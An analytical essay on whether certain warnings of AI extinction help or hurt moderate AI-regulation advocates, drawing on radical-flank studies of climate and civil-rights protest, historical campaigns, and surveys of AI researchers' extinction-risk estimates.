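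Support for a policy can rise without anyone's position changing, as an invented example shows. Suppose a voter prefers the policy that seems closest to her own view on a scale from 0 (no AI rules) to 10 (the strictest rules imaginable). She puts herself at 4, a voluntary code at 2 and licensing at 7, so she prefers the code. Then she hears about a halt and lowers her rating of licensing to 5.5. She now prefers licensing, because it is 1.5 points from her own view and the code is 2 points away.

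This is the best experimental evidence for the contrast argument, and it concerns demands rather than tactics. But participants compared policies without seeing campaigners they might dislike, so their answers could reflect contrast but were unlikely to reflect association. The effect size also varied between samples, possibly because people recruited from an online marketplace were more liberal or more attentive than those in an ordinary opinion panel.

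The results are compatible with those of Simpson and colleagues, who measured support for organisations. Someone may find licensing more reasonable after hearing about a proposed halt without feeling any warmer towards the group that lobbies for licensing. If that happens with AI, MIRI could help moderates' bills without improving the moderates' reputation.

### A week on the motorway

In November 2022, Just Stop Oil, a British group that wanted the government to stop licensing new fossil fuel projects, spent a week blocking the M25, the motorway around London. Researchers knew the dates in advance, so they could survey people before and after the campaign. *Radical Climate Protests Linked to Increases in Public Support for Moderate Organizations* (Ostarek, Simpson and colleagues, 2024) reports the results. Brent Simpson had also led the earlier experiments, so the two studies are not fully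 independent.

YouGov surveyed 1,741 people on the Friday before the protests and 1,415 of them again in the ten days or so after they ended. Social Change Lab's *Radical tactics can increase support for more moderate groups* reports that people whose awareness of Just Stop Oil rose became more supportive of Friends of the Earth, a long-established environmental organisation. Each extra point of awareness was associated with 0.09 points more support for Friends of the Earth and 0.14 points more identification with it, both statistically significant.

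The share of people who supported Friends of the Earth rose from 50.3 to 52.9 per cent, which Social Change Lab says is equivalent to 1.75 million people. The blockades can't explain all of this increase. Average awareness of Just Stop Oil rose by 0.21 points, and each point of awareness was associated with 0.09 points of support. Greater awareness would therefore explain a rise of only about 0.02 points. Average support rose by 0.06 points, so about two-thirds of the increase must have come from something else. Social Change Lab thinks COP27, the United Nations climate summit held at the same time, could explain the overall rise.

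Surveying the same people twice lets researchers compare each person's answers with their earlier ones, which cancels out differences between people that stay the same. For example, committed environmentalists probably know more about Just Stop Oil and like Friends of the Earth more than other people do, so a single survey would show a link between the two even if neither affected the other.

A panel survey can't rule out the effects of other things that changed during the same fortnight. Someone who was off work that week may have watched more news, heard more about both the blockades and the summit, and warmed to environmental groups because of the summit. Random assignment would solve this problem, but researchers can't control who hears about a blocked motorway. Even before the protests, 87 per cent of people said they had heard of Just Stop Oil.

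Social Change Lab replies that if news about the summit explained the link, people whose awareness of Just Stop Oil rose should also have become more supportive of climate policies. Instead, the relationship was slightly negative and not statistically significant. This makes the summit a less likely explanation but does not rule it out, since favourable coverage of environmental groups could improve their image without changing anyone's mind about oil licences.

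The survey may also have helped create the effect by asking about both groups together, which invited people to compare them. The two groups wanted similar things, and the questionnaire, *Radical Flank Effect Survey Questions*, tested policies in line with the demands of both, including an end to new oil and gas licences. Friends of the Earth differed from Just Stop Oil mainly in its methods. Moderates who want AI licensing use much the same methods as MIRI but differ from it in their demands, so the survey is weak evidence on whether demanding a halt helps these moderates.

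### Replications and null results

There is stronger evidence that extreme protest reduces support for the protesters than that it helps moderates. *The activist's dilemma* (Feinberg, Willer and Kovacheff, 2020) reports six experiments, covering movements from animal rights to opposition to abortion, in which people supported a movement less when protesters did things like blocking highways or vandalising property. People thought the actions immoral, felt less connection to the movement and identified with it less. These findings are compatible with those of Simpson's experiments, which Feinberg and Willer also worked on, because an action that reduces support for one group can make a more moderate group look better.

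The preprint *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Support for the Climate Movement and Climate Mitigation Policies* describes a larger experiment in France. A representative sample of 8,001 people read about a peaceful march, the occupation of an office building, a blockade of public transport or damage to infrastructure, while a control group did not. The more extreme the action, the more it reduced support for the activists, willingness to join the climate movement and support for policies such as a carbon tax on fossil fuel companies. The extreme actions did not increase support for a more moderate climate group.

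This result is hard to dismiss because the sample was large. Researchers need about 800 people in each group to detect an effect of 0.14 standard deviations, and the French study had 1,600 in each if the sample was split evenly between its five conditions. A benefit as large as the one Simpson and colleagues found should therefore have shown up, unless French people or the particular descriptions differed in some important way.

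Other studies have found that radical protests damage only the protesters' own standing. Joly, Wagner and Carstens (2025), in *Worth the Risk?*, gave about 1,700 people in Germany a news report in which climate activists either demonstrated in a park beside the transport ministry or blocked the street next to it. People disliked the blockade but supported the demands about as much as before. The sample came from social media and an email list, and two-thirds were men, so it does not represent Germany. Anthropocene Magazine's *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (2025) describes experiments with 178 Australian students and 511 British adults, who also turned against the protesting group but not the wider climate movement.

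One objection to all these experiments is that participants see every protest, however dull. In *Feinberg et al., 2020*, James Ozden, who also worked on the motorway survey, argues that a moderate protest wins more support from each person who hears about it, but that far fewer people hear about it outside a laboratory. Just Stop Oil did attract attention. *Assessing claims of counterproductivity of Just Stop Oil’s civil disobedience* (Berglund, Davis and Finnerty, 2026) found that 427 British newspaper articles classified as sport mentioned climate change in July 2023, when the group was disrupting sporting events, compared with a monthly average of 157 from 2021 to 2024.

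Reaching a hundred times as many people greatly increases a protest's total effect on support, whether each person who hears about it becomes slightly more supportive or slightly less. Ozden's objection therefore works best for salience, where being noticed is itself the aim. "Everyone dies" may likewise get more attention than a careful sentence about probabilities, since more people will probably repeat it.

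Berglund and colleagues conclude that Just Stop Oil did not turn the public against climate policies and made new oil and gas licences a more prominent political issue. They consider the group's effect on support for the climate movement more ambiguous. Reviewing earlier work, they say surveys conducted around real events support the radical flank effect only "to a very small extent".

### Changes over time in Germany

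Most experiments measure people's reactions within minutes, but a campaign may last for years. *Radical climate protests shaped portrayals of moderate activists and reader attitudes in German news media* (Mayrhofer, Fassnacht and colleagues, 2026) followed two groups over a longer period. Fridays for Future mainly held authorised demonstrations, while Last Generation blocked roads and vandalised property. The study used an AI model to rate how favourable 2,376 articles from eight news outlets and 225,121 reader comments were to Fridays for Future. The model's ratings matched those of human readers about as well as the readers' ratings matched one another.

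The table shows how the odds of a more favourable comment about Fridays for Future changed when ten more articles about either group had appeared in the previous 30 days.

| Ten more articles about | Comments at left-leaning outlets | Comments at right-leaning outlets |
|---|---|---|
| Fridays for Future | −10% | +4% |
| Last Generation | +7% | −5% |

Last Generation's protests therefore helped the moderates among readers of left-leaning outlets and hurt them among readers of right-leaning ones. In the news articles, coverage of Last Generation helped the moderates at both kinds of outlet, but only by comparison. Articles became less favourable to Fridays for Future after a run of stories about Fridays for Future itself, but not after a run about Last Generation.

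These effects faded, and the researchers found no lasting gain for Fridays for Future from the accumulated coverage of Last Generation. At left-leaning outlets, the odds of a favourable comment rose by 14 per cent for every 100 articles about Fridays for Future but only 7 per cent for every 100 about Last Generation. This suggests that Last Generation slowed a rise that was already under way.

People who comment on news stories are more politically engaged than most voters, and other events may have affected both the coverage and the comments. But the results may explain why experiments disagree. A test minutes after people read about a radical group may detect a benefit that disappears within months, and the average effect may depend on how many participants already sympathise with the cause.

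### When moderates gain

Moderates are more likely to benefit if people can tell them apart from the radicals. Social Change Lab thinks its result may apply best to large movements, such as the climate movement, where the difference is clear. Simpson and colleagues made the difference obvious by presenting one group straight after the other. They acknowledge that this makes people more likely to contrast the two groups, and that people who hear about the moderates later may instead extend their dislike of the radicals to them. Most voters rarely hear about AI campaigners and probably could not name two groups. The donor whom MacAskill failed to persuade thought "AI safety" meant stopping AI and had not separated the factions at all.

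Opponents can make it harder to tell radicals and moderates apart. The Daily Mail, a right-leaning British newspaper, mentioned Just Stop Oil in 2,506 articles over about three years. Berglund and colleagues found that 792 of them used "eco-zealot" or a similar form, generally as another word for a climate activist. "Doomer" can have the same effect in the AI debate, since a critic can apply it both to Yudkowsky and to someone who wants compulsory audits. Simpson and colleagues expect such labelling to shrink any benefit to moderates, and in extreme cases to harm them, but they did not test this.

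Moderates can respond by disowning the radicals. In Simpson and colleagues' experiments they did not, and the researchers think the contrast would have been stronger if they had. Moderates in the AI debate may already be doing something similar. Maxime Fournes, speaking for PauseAI, says that people like Yoshua Bengio deliberately keep some distance from its advocacy to protect a middle-ground position, which reduces the group's visible support. But a journalist could still put Bengio in the same camp as Yudkowsky and Soares, because all three signed the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence warning.

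Moderates who distance themselves from radicals hurt the radicals, as Fournes points out, and perhaps themselves too. A moderate who calls MIRI unreasonable to look sensible gives opponents a quotation to use against the whole cause. She can avoid this by saying which policy she rejects and why, without suggesting that the danger is imaginary.

People's existing views also seem to matter, although the evidence conflicts. Simpson and colleagues found that the benefit to moderates did not depend on whether participants were Republicans, Democrats or independents. In the motorway survey, as people learned more about Just Stop Oil, those who identified little with Friends of the Earth tended to become less supportive of climate policies, and those who identified strongly with it tended to become more supportive. This trend was weak, and not statistically significant when the researchers looked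 only at changes between the two surveys. The German comments show this split more clearly.

The agreement between conservatives and liberals in Engagious's groups suggests that AI is a less partisan issue so far. If that continues, blunt warnings may cause less of the backlash seen among German readers of right-leaning outlets. But if AI becomes a party issue, radicals could increase support for moderates among people who already want regulation but reduce it among the legislators whose votes moderates still need.

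No published experiment is known to have used AI groups, whether real ones such as PauseAI and StopAI or invented ones. Most of the experiments on climate protest would be a poor guide to PauseAI's effect on moderates, even if they all agreed, because PauseAI does not endorse disruptive civil disobedience. The untried test of "might" against "will" could be extended to fill this gap. A week after the warning, participants would read a licensing proposal from a separate group, and some would first read an opponent who calls both groups doomers. Researchers could then see whether the licensing group and its proposal each gain or lose support.

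## Past movements that made absolute or catastrophic claims

People debating AI warnings also look to older campaigns, because experiments cannot show whether a movement changed the law. The American civil rights movement had a radical wing but did not predict a catastrophe. Campaigners against nuclear weapons and the climate group Extinction Rebellion warned of mass death. "Defund the Police" was a drastic demand.

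### Donors and the civil rights movement

The sociologist Herbert Haines did the best-known historical research on radical flanks, in a 1984 article and a 1988 book, *Black Radicals and the Civil Rights Mainstream*. To test the common assumption that militants had damaged the civil rights movement, he gathered figures on outside income, such as gifts from churches, unions, companies and foundations, for seven organisations from 1952 to 1970. They ranged from the moderate National Urban League to the Student Nonviolent Coordinating Committee (SNCC), which he placed at the radical end.

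*An Imperfect Assessment of Movement Flank Actions* (Morgan, 1990) reviewed Haines's book. The moderates' outside income generally rose from 1957, and the whole movement's income grew dramatically in the 1960s. After 1965, income generally fell at the two most radical groups, SNCC and then the Congress of Racial Equality. Haines concluded that the radicals had made white donors more eager to support moderates. According to the Rockefeller Archive Center, the Ford Foundation's largest grants in this field in the late 1960s went to two moderate groups, the Urban League and the NAACP.

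The evidence has large gaps. Haines had to estimate or leave out 46 per cent of the income figures, and he had no income data for the Black Panthers or the Black Muslims, whose growing appeal is part of his argument. The timing also fits his argument poorly, because the moderates' income began to rise about nine years before "Black Power" became a national slogan in 1966. Haines also credits radicals with helping to pass the Civil Rights Act of 1964 and the Voting Rights Act of 1965, which met old demands of the moderates. Earlier unrest may have helped, but the most famous radicals came too late. The Black Panthers formed in 1966, and the Watts riot in Los Angeles began five days after President Johnson signed the Voting Rights Act.

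Donations are also a poor measure of political success. *Do Contemporaneous Armed Challenges Affect the Outcomes of Mass Nonviolent Campaigns?* (Chenoweth and Schock, 2015) cites research by Omar Wasow on thousands of American counties in the 1960s and 1970s. Wasow found that voters near violent protests became more likely to choose Republicans, while more frequent nonviolent protest led voters to support Democrats. The same radicals could therefore have increased donations to moderates and lost them votes.

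Chenoweth and Schock's study covers 106 mainly nonviolent campaigns between 1900 and 2006 that aimed to remove a government, end an occupation or secede. Of the 48 that had an armed group fighting alongside them, 46 per cent succeeded, compared with 60 per cent of the other 58. With so few campaigns, the gap could be due to chance. The margin of error runs from a success rate about 33 points lower with an armed group to one 4 points higher.

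Nonviolent campaigns with an armed flank drew about 50,000 people at their peak, and those without one drew about 100,000, after adjusting for each country's population. Chenoweth and Schock think violence may have kept people away, but they accept that low turnout may have encouraged violence. They conclude that large nonviolent campaigns often succeed despite armed flanks but seldom because of them.

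MIRI has no armed wing, so these figures barely apply to it. Chenoweth and Schock mention an older study, by Deana Rohlinger, that is closer to its situation. Rohlinger found that moderate groups opposed to abortion could benefit from the more extreme rhetoric of rigid groups, but had to distance themselves when those groups used violence. This supports the idea that strong words can help allies, though it comes from a single movement. Donors may also respond differently than they did in the 1960s. The donor MacAskill approached had heard radical demands and decided not to fund AI safety at all.

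### The nuclear freeze

The nuclear freeze campaign of the early 1980s is the closest precedent for MIRI's campaign. Its supporters feared the end of humanity and asked two rival powers, the United States and the Soviet Union, to jointly stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons.

The public already feared nuclear war. *‘Remember! It’s Only a Movie!’* (Overpeck, 2012) cites a poll from late 1981 in which three-quarters of Americans expected one within a few years. By 1982, as many as eight in ten supported a nuclear freeze, although about as many doubted that the Soviet Union would keep its word. That June, hundreds of thousands of people marched in New York. An international halt can therefore be popular, but MIRI's treaty faces the same doubt about China, and most people consider an AI catastrophe unlikely.

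Nuclear freeze campaigners mostly hedged their warnings of extinction. Scientists including the astronomer Carl Sagan warned in 1983 that even a small nuclear war could cause a "nuclear winter" that might wipe out humanity, but by then the freeze had already won most of its public support. Jonathan Schell had warned of extinction in his 1982 bestseller *The Fate of the Earth*, and he made a drastic demand without claiming certainty. He accepted that nobody could know whether a nuclear war would cause extinction, but argued that possibility and certainty were morally the same, because people had no right to gamble with the species.

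The nuclear freeze never became policy. In May 1983 the House of Representatives passed a nonbinding resolution supporting it, and President Reagan, who opposed it, won 49 states the next year. In 1987 he signed a treaty that abolished a class of missiles. Historians still disagree about how much the protests influenced his decision and how much was due to Mikhail Gorbachev, the new Soviet leader.

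### *The Day After*

On 20 November 1983, about 100 million Americans watched *The Day After*, an ABC television film about a nuclear attack on the area around Kansas City. Nuclear freeze groups got advance copies and organised viewing parties, expecting the film to win them support. Supporters of nuclear deterrence feared it would cause hysteria.

Surveys before and after the broadcast found that neither expectation came true. Crossen, Smith and colleagues (1986) telephoned random samples of Americans that evening for *Before and After The Day After*. The film did not transform views of armaments or nuclear war, and messages to the White House, Congress and antinuclear groups gave no sign of a new crusade. The one surprise was a swing towards Reagan. Overpeck also cites a George Washington University poll, possibly from the same research, in which support for the freeze movement did not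 change.

In *Fallout From The Day After*, Schofield and Pavelchak (1989) asked about more than policy and found more change. They surveyed households two weeks before the film and again afterwards. The salience of nuclear war changed substantially. People thought survival less likely and less desirable and felt less able to help prevent a war, but they were also more likely to say they would take part in antinuclear activities, especially if they had watched the film.

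Witte's model of fear predicts that people who feel less able to do anything will avoid the subject, but these respondents said they intended to act. One explanation is that a person can doubt that her efforts matter and still think she ought to try. Another is that it is easy to say so in a survey, and Crossen and colleagues found no sign that many people followed through.

Many of the changes appeared in people who had not watched the film. Schofield and Pavelchak think the publicity had affected everyone, which is plausible, since the controversy had filled newspapers for weeks. But on 23 November, three days after the broadcast, the Soviet Union walked out of arms talks in Geneva as new American missiles reached West Germany. Without a group that had missed both the film and the news, the researchers could not tell whether the publicity or the walkout had made people gloomier.

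Like MIRI's claim, the film's was conditional. It showed what would happen if a nuclear war broke out. Hardly anyone disputed this, but people still disagreed about policy. Freeze supporters took the horror as a reason to stop building weapons. Reagan said the film told people nothing new, and that preventing such a war was "why we're doing what we're doing". Similarly, a government could accept that superintelligence built with present methods would kill everyone, and conclude that it must build one first with better methods. To prevent this, MIRI also has to persuade governments that nobody knows how to build superintelligence safely.

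*The Day After* may have had its greatest effect through Reagan, who wrote that it left him "greatly depressed". An article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists calls the film a turning point for foreign policy because of its effect on him. But Overpeck found no immediate change in his policy. Reagan went ahead with the missiles in Europe and sped up research on the Strategic Defense Initiative, a planned shield against nuclear attack that he saw as the best hope of preventing a war. Fear led him to look for a technical solution as well as a diplomatic one, and a leader frightened of AI might do the same.

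### Memories of war

Trippenbach and colleagues attribute the film's success to its viewers' knowledge of Hiroshima and memories of wartime bombing, which have no equivalent for AI. They add that people who remembered the war built the earlier movement against the spread of nuclear weapons, which produced treaties and an international inspection agency.

Memories of the Second World War probably did make nuclear war easier to imagine, and they may explain why so many people expected one. But the argument depends on the film having worked, and surveys suggest that it raised concern without changing views on policy. The argument also fits the American audience badly. The median American in 1983 was about 31, too young to remember the war, and the mainland had escaped the bombing that destroyed cities in Europe and Japan. Most viewers knew about Hiroshima from books and pictures.

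If such indirect knowledge was enough, AI campaigners may need one well-documented event that people can picture, rather than an audience with personal experience of a disaster. The breach at Hugging Face helped persuade Engagious's groups for this reason, though a hacked website is far less serious than a destroyed city.

### Extinction Rebellion

Extinction Rebellion began in Britain in October 2018. Its name refers to the loss of other species as well as the danger to humans. The group wanted the government to declare a climate emergency, cut net greenhouse gas emissions to zero by 2025 and set up a citizens' assembly to lead the effort. In April 2019 its members blocked roads and bridges in central London for more than a week.

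Roger Hallam, a co-founder of Extinction Rebellion, told the BBC in August 2019 that climate change would kill six billion people this century, and said the science predicted this. Scientists consulted by the fact-checking site Climate Feedback rejected the claim. Ken Caldeira, a climate scientist who has long called for deep cuts in emissions, said that no analysis in the quality scientific literature gave such an outcome any substantial probability. That October, the BBC's Andrew Neil asked Zion Lights, a spokesperson for the group, for evidence that billions would die. She admitted that scientists disputed the claim, and much of the interview was about the number instead of emissions.

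This exchange illustrates the burden-of-proof problem. Lights could have defended the claim that climate change will kill many people, which few scientists would dispute, but Neil could ask her to defend the larger one. MIRI's position is somewhat different, because scientists could check Hallam's number against published projections and nobody has comparable projections for superintelligence. An interviewer can still point out that many experts disagree with MIRI, but can't cite research that rules out its claim.

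Extinction Rebellion got part of what it asked for. Parliament approved a motion declaring a climate emergency on 1 May 2019, and six select committees later commissioned a citizens' assembly, though only to advise them. In June 2019 the government put a net zero emissions target into law, but for 2050 instead of 2025, the date the group had demanded.

Waging Nonviolence's *Where is the AI safety movement?*, an article by a member of Social Change Lab, credits Extinction Rebellion's "Summer of Uprising" with making Parliament adopt the language of emergency. But that protest took place in July, more than two months after the vote. The April protests are a more likely cause, but the BBC also broadcast a David Attenborough documentary about climate change on 18 April, and Greta Thunberg addressed politicians in Parliament on 23 April. The 2050 target has an even clearer separate cause, since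 ministers asked their official climate advisers about it two weeks before Extinction Rebellion launched, and the advisers recommended that date.

Polls were also mixed. When YouGov asked about the April protests, roughly half of the British public opposed them and just over a third supported them. By June, about a quarter named the environment among the country's most important issues, then a YouGov record. So concern about the environment rose while most people with an opinion disliked the protesters, as later happened with Just Stop Oil. But Thunberg and Attenborough could have caused the rise without the protests, and a national poll can't separate the three influences.

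The polls also don't show what effect Hallam's prediction had. He made it after Parliament's vote and after the rise in concern, so it can't have caused either. If it did harm, it more likely hurt the group's later reputation, and critics can add such claims to their lists of expired climate predictions.

### "Defund the Police"

After a Minneapolis police officer murdered George Floyd in May 2020, millions of Americans protested and many adopted the slogan "Defund the Police". Some meant moving part of the police budget to housing or mental health care, while others meant having no police. That June, Mariame Kaba, a campaigner for abolition, wrote a New York Times article headlined "Yes, We Mean Literally Abolish the Police".

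Opponents chose the second meaning. Joe Biden, then running for president, said that he opposed defunding the police, but Donald Trump's campaign still tied him to the radicals with an advertisement in which someone calls the emergency number and reaches a recorded message. Biden still won. After Democrats lost seats in the House, the senior congressman James Clyburn, who had been active in SNCC's early days, blamed the slogan. He compared it to "Burn, baby, burn", a 1960s slogan that he thought had destroyed that movement. He remembers the period as much gloomier than Haines's figures for the moderates' income suggest.

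Polls only partly support the usual account that the slogan "defund the police" spoiled popular reforms and that even Black voters who wanted those reforms disliked it. In June 2020, ABC News and Ipsos found that 34 per cent of Americans supported the movement to "defund the police" and 64 per cent opposed it. When the pollsters instead described the policy as moving money from police budgets to mental health, housing and education, 39 per cent supported it. The slogan may have reduced support by about five points, but the policy was unpopular under either description. Among Black Americans, 57 per cent supported the slogan.

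The answer was different when Gallup asked that summer about reducing police budgets and shifting the money to social programmes, with 47 per cent in favour, including 70 per cent of Black Americans. Yet 81 per cent of Black Americans also told Gallup that they wanted the police to spend at least as much time in their area as they already did. Someone who thinks the police should keep patrolling but do fewer other jobs could want both, but the slogan didn't express that view.

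In June 2020 and September 2021, the Pew Research Center asked people about police spending in their own area, without using a slogan in the question.

| Wanted local police spending to | June 2020 | September 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Increase (all adults) | 31% | 47% |
| Decrease (all adults) | 25% | 15% |
| Decrease (Black adults) | 42% | 23% |

Opinion moved sharply against the demand to "defund the police", including among Black Americans. The slogan may have contributed by linking spending cuts with having no police. But murders also rose by nearly 30 per cent in 2020, the largest annual increase on record, and that alone might have made voters want more police, even if they had never heard the slogan.

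The slogan's effect on moderate reforms is no clearer. A federal bill to restrict chokeholds and make it easier to sue officers passed the House but failed in the Senate, where negotiations ended in September 2021. The bill would not have defunded the police, so its failure fits the association argument. But within a year of Floyd's death, more than 30 states had passed laws on police oversight or the use of force, which fits the contrast argument. The video of his death, which most Americans had seen or heard about, could explain those laws even if the slogan had no effect.

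"Defund the Police" is a better comparison for "shut it down" than for "everyone dies", because it was a demand rather than a prediction. It suggests that a short demand is dangerous when supporters disagree about what it means. MIRI has reduced this risk by publishing a draft treaty that would let people keep using current AI. But few voters will read the treaty, and opponents can still tell them that "shut it down" means taking away the chatbot they use at work.

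### Remembered and forgotten campaigns

These four movements are famous, which makes them a biased sample. Absolute slogans are easier to remember than careful sentences, so people probably remember a larger share of the successful campaigns that used them. Suppose 100 campaigns use an absolute slogan and 10 succeed, while another 100 use careful language and 20 succeed. If people remember 9 of the 10 successful slogan campaigns but only 6 of the 20 successful careful ones, slogans will seem to work better even though they worked half as often.

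The bias can also favor examples of failure. "Defund the Police" is famous as a failure because opponents continued to quote it, and people who dislike radical slogans have reason to keep citing it. A campaigner can therefore support either side by choosing which example to use.

Researchers can avoid this by choosing cases without regard to how famous they are. Chenoweth and Schock note that most studies that find a positive radical flank effect look at a single movement, often an American one, and that the few broader studies give the effect little support. For instance, William Gamson drew a random sample of 53 American protest groups active between 1800 and 1945 and found that groups were no more likely to succeed if a more militant group was pursuing the same general interests. Nobody appears to have drawn a similar sample of campaigns that predicted catastrophe, recording how certain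 each one sounded.

The four cases also differ in too many ways for anyone to isolate the effect of certainty.

| Movement | Predicted outcome | How certain | Demand | Methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Civil rights radicals | Nothing like extinction | Does not apply | Black Power, rapid change | Direct action, and armed self-defence for some |
| Nuclear freeze | Extinction or ruin after a nuclear war | Mostly "could" | Halt by both superpowers | Marches, lobbying, local votes |
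| Extinction Rebellion | Mass death from climate change | Some leaders said "will" | Net zero emissions by 2025 | Blocked roads and bridges |
| "Defund the Police" | None | Does not apply | Smaller police budgets, or none | Mostly peaceful protests, some riots |

Only Extinction Rebellion had prominent leaders who predicted mass death as a certainty, and it also blocked roads, a tactic most of the public opposed. The nuclear freeze movement's demand was the most popular and the most like MIRI's, but its warnings were hedged and its supporters already expected a war. Campaigners cannot tell from comparing the two whether to say "will" or "might", because the movements also differed in what they opposed, what they demanded and when they campaigned.

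## What surveys show about researchers' views of extinction risk

An interviewer can cite surveys of AI researchers to show how far experts disagree with MIRI. Many researchers think AI could cause a catastrophe, but few think it almost certainly will. In the largest recent survey, the typical researcher put the chance of human extinction, or something comparably bad, at 10 per cent.

### The AI Impacts survey

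AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. It collected answers to the latest survey in December 2024 and published them in September 2026. According to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) ("It's not only the tech companies' rebels who are afraid"), an article on the Hungarian financial news site Portfolio, the group wrote to 19,874 addresses of people who had published in six leading conferences and journals in 2023. It received 2,052 replies and analysed 1,580 after removing people it had invited by mistake.

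In its main question, AI Impacts asked researchers for the probability that future AI advances will cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of the species. The mean answer was 18.3 per cent and the median was 10 per cent. Across this and two other wordings of the question, which drew 1,489 answers in total, 51 per cent of researchers put the risk at 10 per cent or more, and 26 per cent put it at 25 per cent or more. Hanania writes in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* that a quarter of researchers gave 1 per cent or less, and the highest answers were 100 per cent.

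The mean is well above the median because some researchers gave very high answers. If ten researchers answered 0, 1, 1, 5, 10, 10, 10, 20, 30 and 95 per cent, the mean would be 18.2 and the median would be 10. Without the last researcher, the mean would fall to 9.7 and the median would stay at 10.

People often confuse the median with the mean. IFLScience, a popular science site, reported the median of an earlier AI Impacts survey as the "mean prediction". A campaigner who wants to say what a typical researcher thinks should quote the median. But a legislator who thinks each of the ten researchers is equally likely to be right should use the mean, about 18 per cent, because she has to allow for the possibility that the most pessimistic one is right.

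### How wording changes the answer

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the answers of 2,778 researchers to AI Impacts' previous survey, which ran in October 2023. Most of them answered one of three randomly assigned versions of the extinction question.

| What the 2023 question asked about | Answers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances causing extinction or similar disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
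| The same, within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |
| The same, because humans cannot control advanced AI | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |

The last version describes only one of the ways AI could cause extinction, so its probability can't be higher than that of the first. Yet researchers gave it higher answers. Chance may explain part of the gap, since different people answered each version. But psychologists have long known that people can judge a specific story more likely than the general category it belongs to, because they can picture the story. If that happened here, many researchers had no settled number and produced one when asked.

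The proportion of researchers who put the risk at 10 per cent or more ranged from 41 to 51 per cent across these versions. It was 38 per cent for a related question about the likelihood of "extremely bad" outcomes once machines could outperform people at everything. AI Impacts considered the results consistent and, in a post quoted by DailyAI, summarised them as about a third to a half of researchers. That is a fair rough summary, but it lets campaigners say "half" and their opponents say "barely a third" when citing the same survey.

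Wording has a much larger effect on researchers' forecasts of when AI will overtake people. In the December 2024 survey, they gave a 50 per cent chance that by 2042 machines would do every task better and more cheaply than humans. When AI Impacts asked when every occupation could be automated, their answer was 2098. The two events sound almost the same, but the answers are 56 years apart, and Portfolio says the survey's organisers don't know why.

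The median risk estimate doubled between the last two surveys, from 5 to 10 per cent, but a small shift in researchers' answers can cause a jump of that size. People tend to answer in round numbers, so few choose 7 or 8. If 49 per cent of researchers say 10 or more and nearly everyone else says 5 or less, the median is 5. If 51 per cent say 10 or more the next year, the median is 10. The mean, which does not jump in this way, rose only from 16.2 to 18.3 per cent.

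Researchers may also have made different assumptions about what governments will do. When Kestin and Soares reused the question for their Harvard audience, they added that companies would proceed "largely unimpeded", which they acknowledge may have raised the answers. AI Impacts set no such condition. One of Hanania's readers pointed out that some optimistic researchers presumably expect governments to restrict AI. A legislator who cited their low estimates as a reason not to regulate would be overlooking that the estimates partly depend on regulation.

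### Who replied

Nine in ten of the researchers AI Impacts invited in 2024 did not answer. If worried people were more likely to reply, the survey overstates concern. Suppose a fraction *s* of those who replied put the risk at 10 per cent or more, and such people were *k* times as likely to reply as everyone else. The true fraction among all the researchers invited would be

(*s* / *k*) / (*s* / *k* + 1 − *s*).

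With *s* at 0.51, the true share would be 34 per cent if worried researchers were twice as likely to reply, and 26 per cent if they were three times as likely. Even in the latter case, about a quarter of the field would give a one in ten chance of catastrophe.

Grace and colleagues checked for nonresponse bias in 2023 and found that most groups replied at similar rates. This is reassuring about the groups they could compare, but they couldn't check whether people who ignored the survey had different views on extinction. Katja Grace, who led all four surveys, defends them in AI Impacts' *FAQ*, saying that misunderstandings have led people to underestimate how robust the method is.

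Bias could also run the other way. The organisers think they reached too few people at the leading AI companies, because those companies now publish less in the venues used for the sample. Kestin and Soares suggest that people who think AI will probably kill everyone may never become AI researchers, or may leave the field, so it may consist largely of people who find the risk tolerable.

Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* connects the 2023 survey with effective altruism and repeats the complaint that talk of extinction distracts from present harms. The organisers' sympathies can affect which questions a survey asks, but they don't change the answers researchers gave. A more basic limit, as the organisers warn, is that machine learning researchers aren't necessarily good at forecasting unprecedented events.

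### Why researchers disagree

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts to find out why their estimates of P(doom), the probability of an AI catastrophe, differ so much. He found two groups, one that sees AI as a tool people can control and one that sees it as an agent they may not be able to control. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) reports that, in his findings, the first group gives low estimates of the risk and the second gives high ones.

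Many of the experts were highly skilled in machine learning but knew little about basic ideas in AI safety. Only 21 per cent had heard of "instrumental convergence", the usual name for MIRI's point that more resources and fewer rivals help with almost any goal. The experts who knew least about AI safety were also the least concerned.

Field's data could mean that researchers dismiss MIRI's claim because they have not studied the argument for it, as MIRI might conclude. The data could also mean that people who are already worried are more likely to read about safety. Separating the two explanations would require teaching the concepts to a randomly chosen half of a group of researchers and comparing how the two halves' estimates change. The few self-described experts at the Harvard event did not raise their estimates after hearing Soares.

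His findings suggest that the dispute with the "controllable tool" group has little to do with certainty. Researchers who see AI as a tool reject the step in MIRI's argument where a capable system starts to behave as though it has goals. They would reject "superintelligence might kill everyone" for the same reason, though it might irritate them less. Explaining why a tool might come to act like an agent is more likely to persuade them than either version of the warning.

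*Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026), by an academic AI researcher, describes an October 2026 workshop held by the safety nonprofit FAR.AI, where the academics disliked speculating. The paper attributes this to the "AI winters", the periods after earlier researchers had promised far more than they could deliver and damaged the field's reputation. Academics who learned to distrust bold predictions of success are likely to distrust predictions of doom too. The researcher has also met colleagues who say that AI will surely surpass people at every mental task soon enough, yet seem to live as they did before. A survey answer may therefore be a poor measure of how seriously a respondent takes the risk.

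### Smaller surveys from 2026

The AI Impacts answers predate the breach at Hugging Face and the resignations and warnings of September 2026. More recent surveys are smaller and use looser questions.

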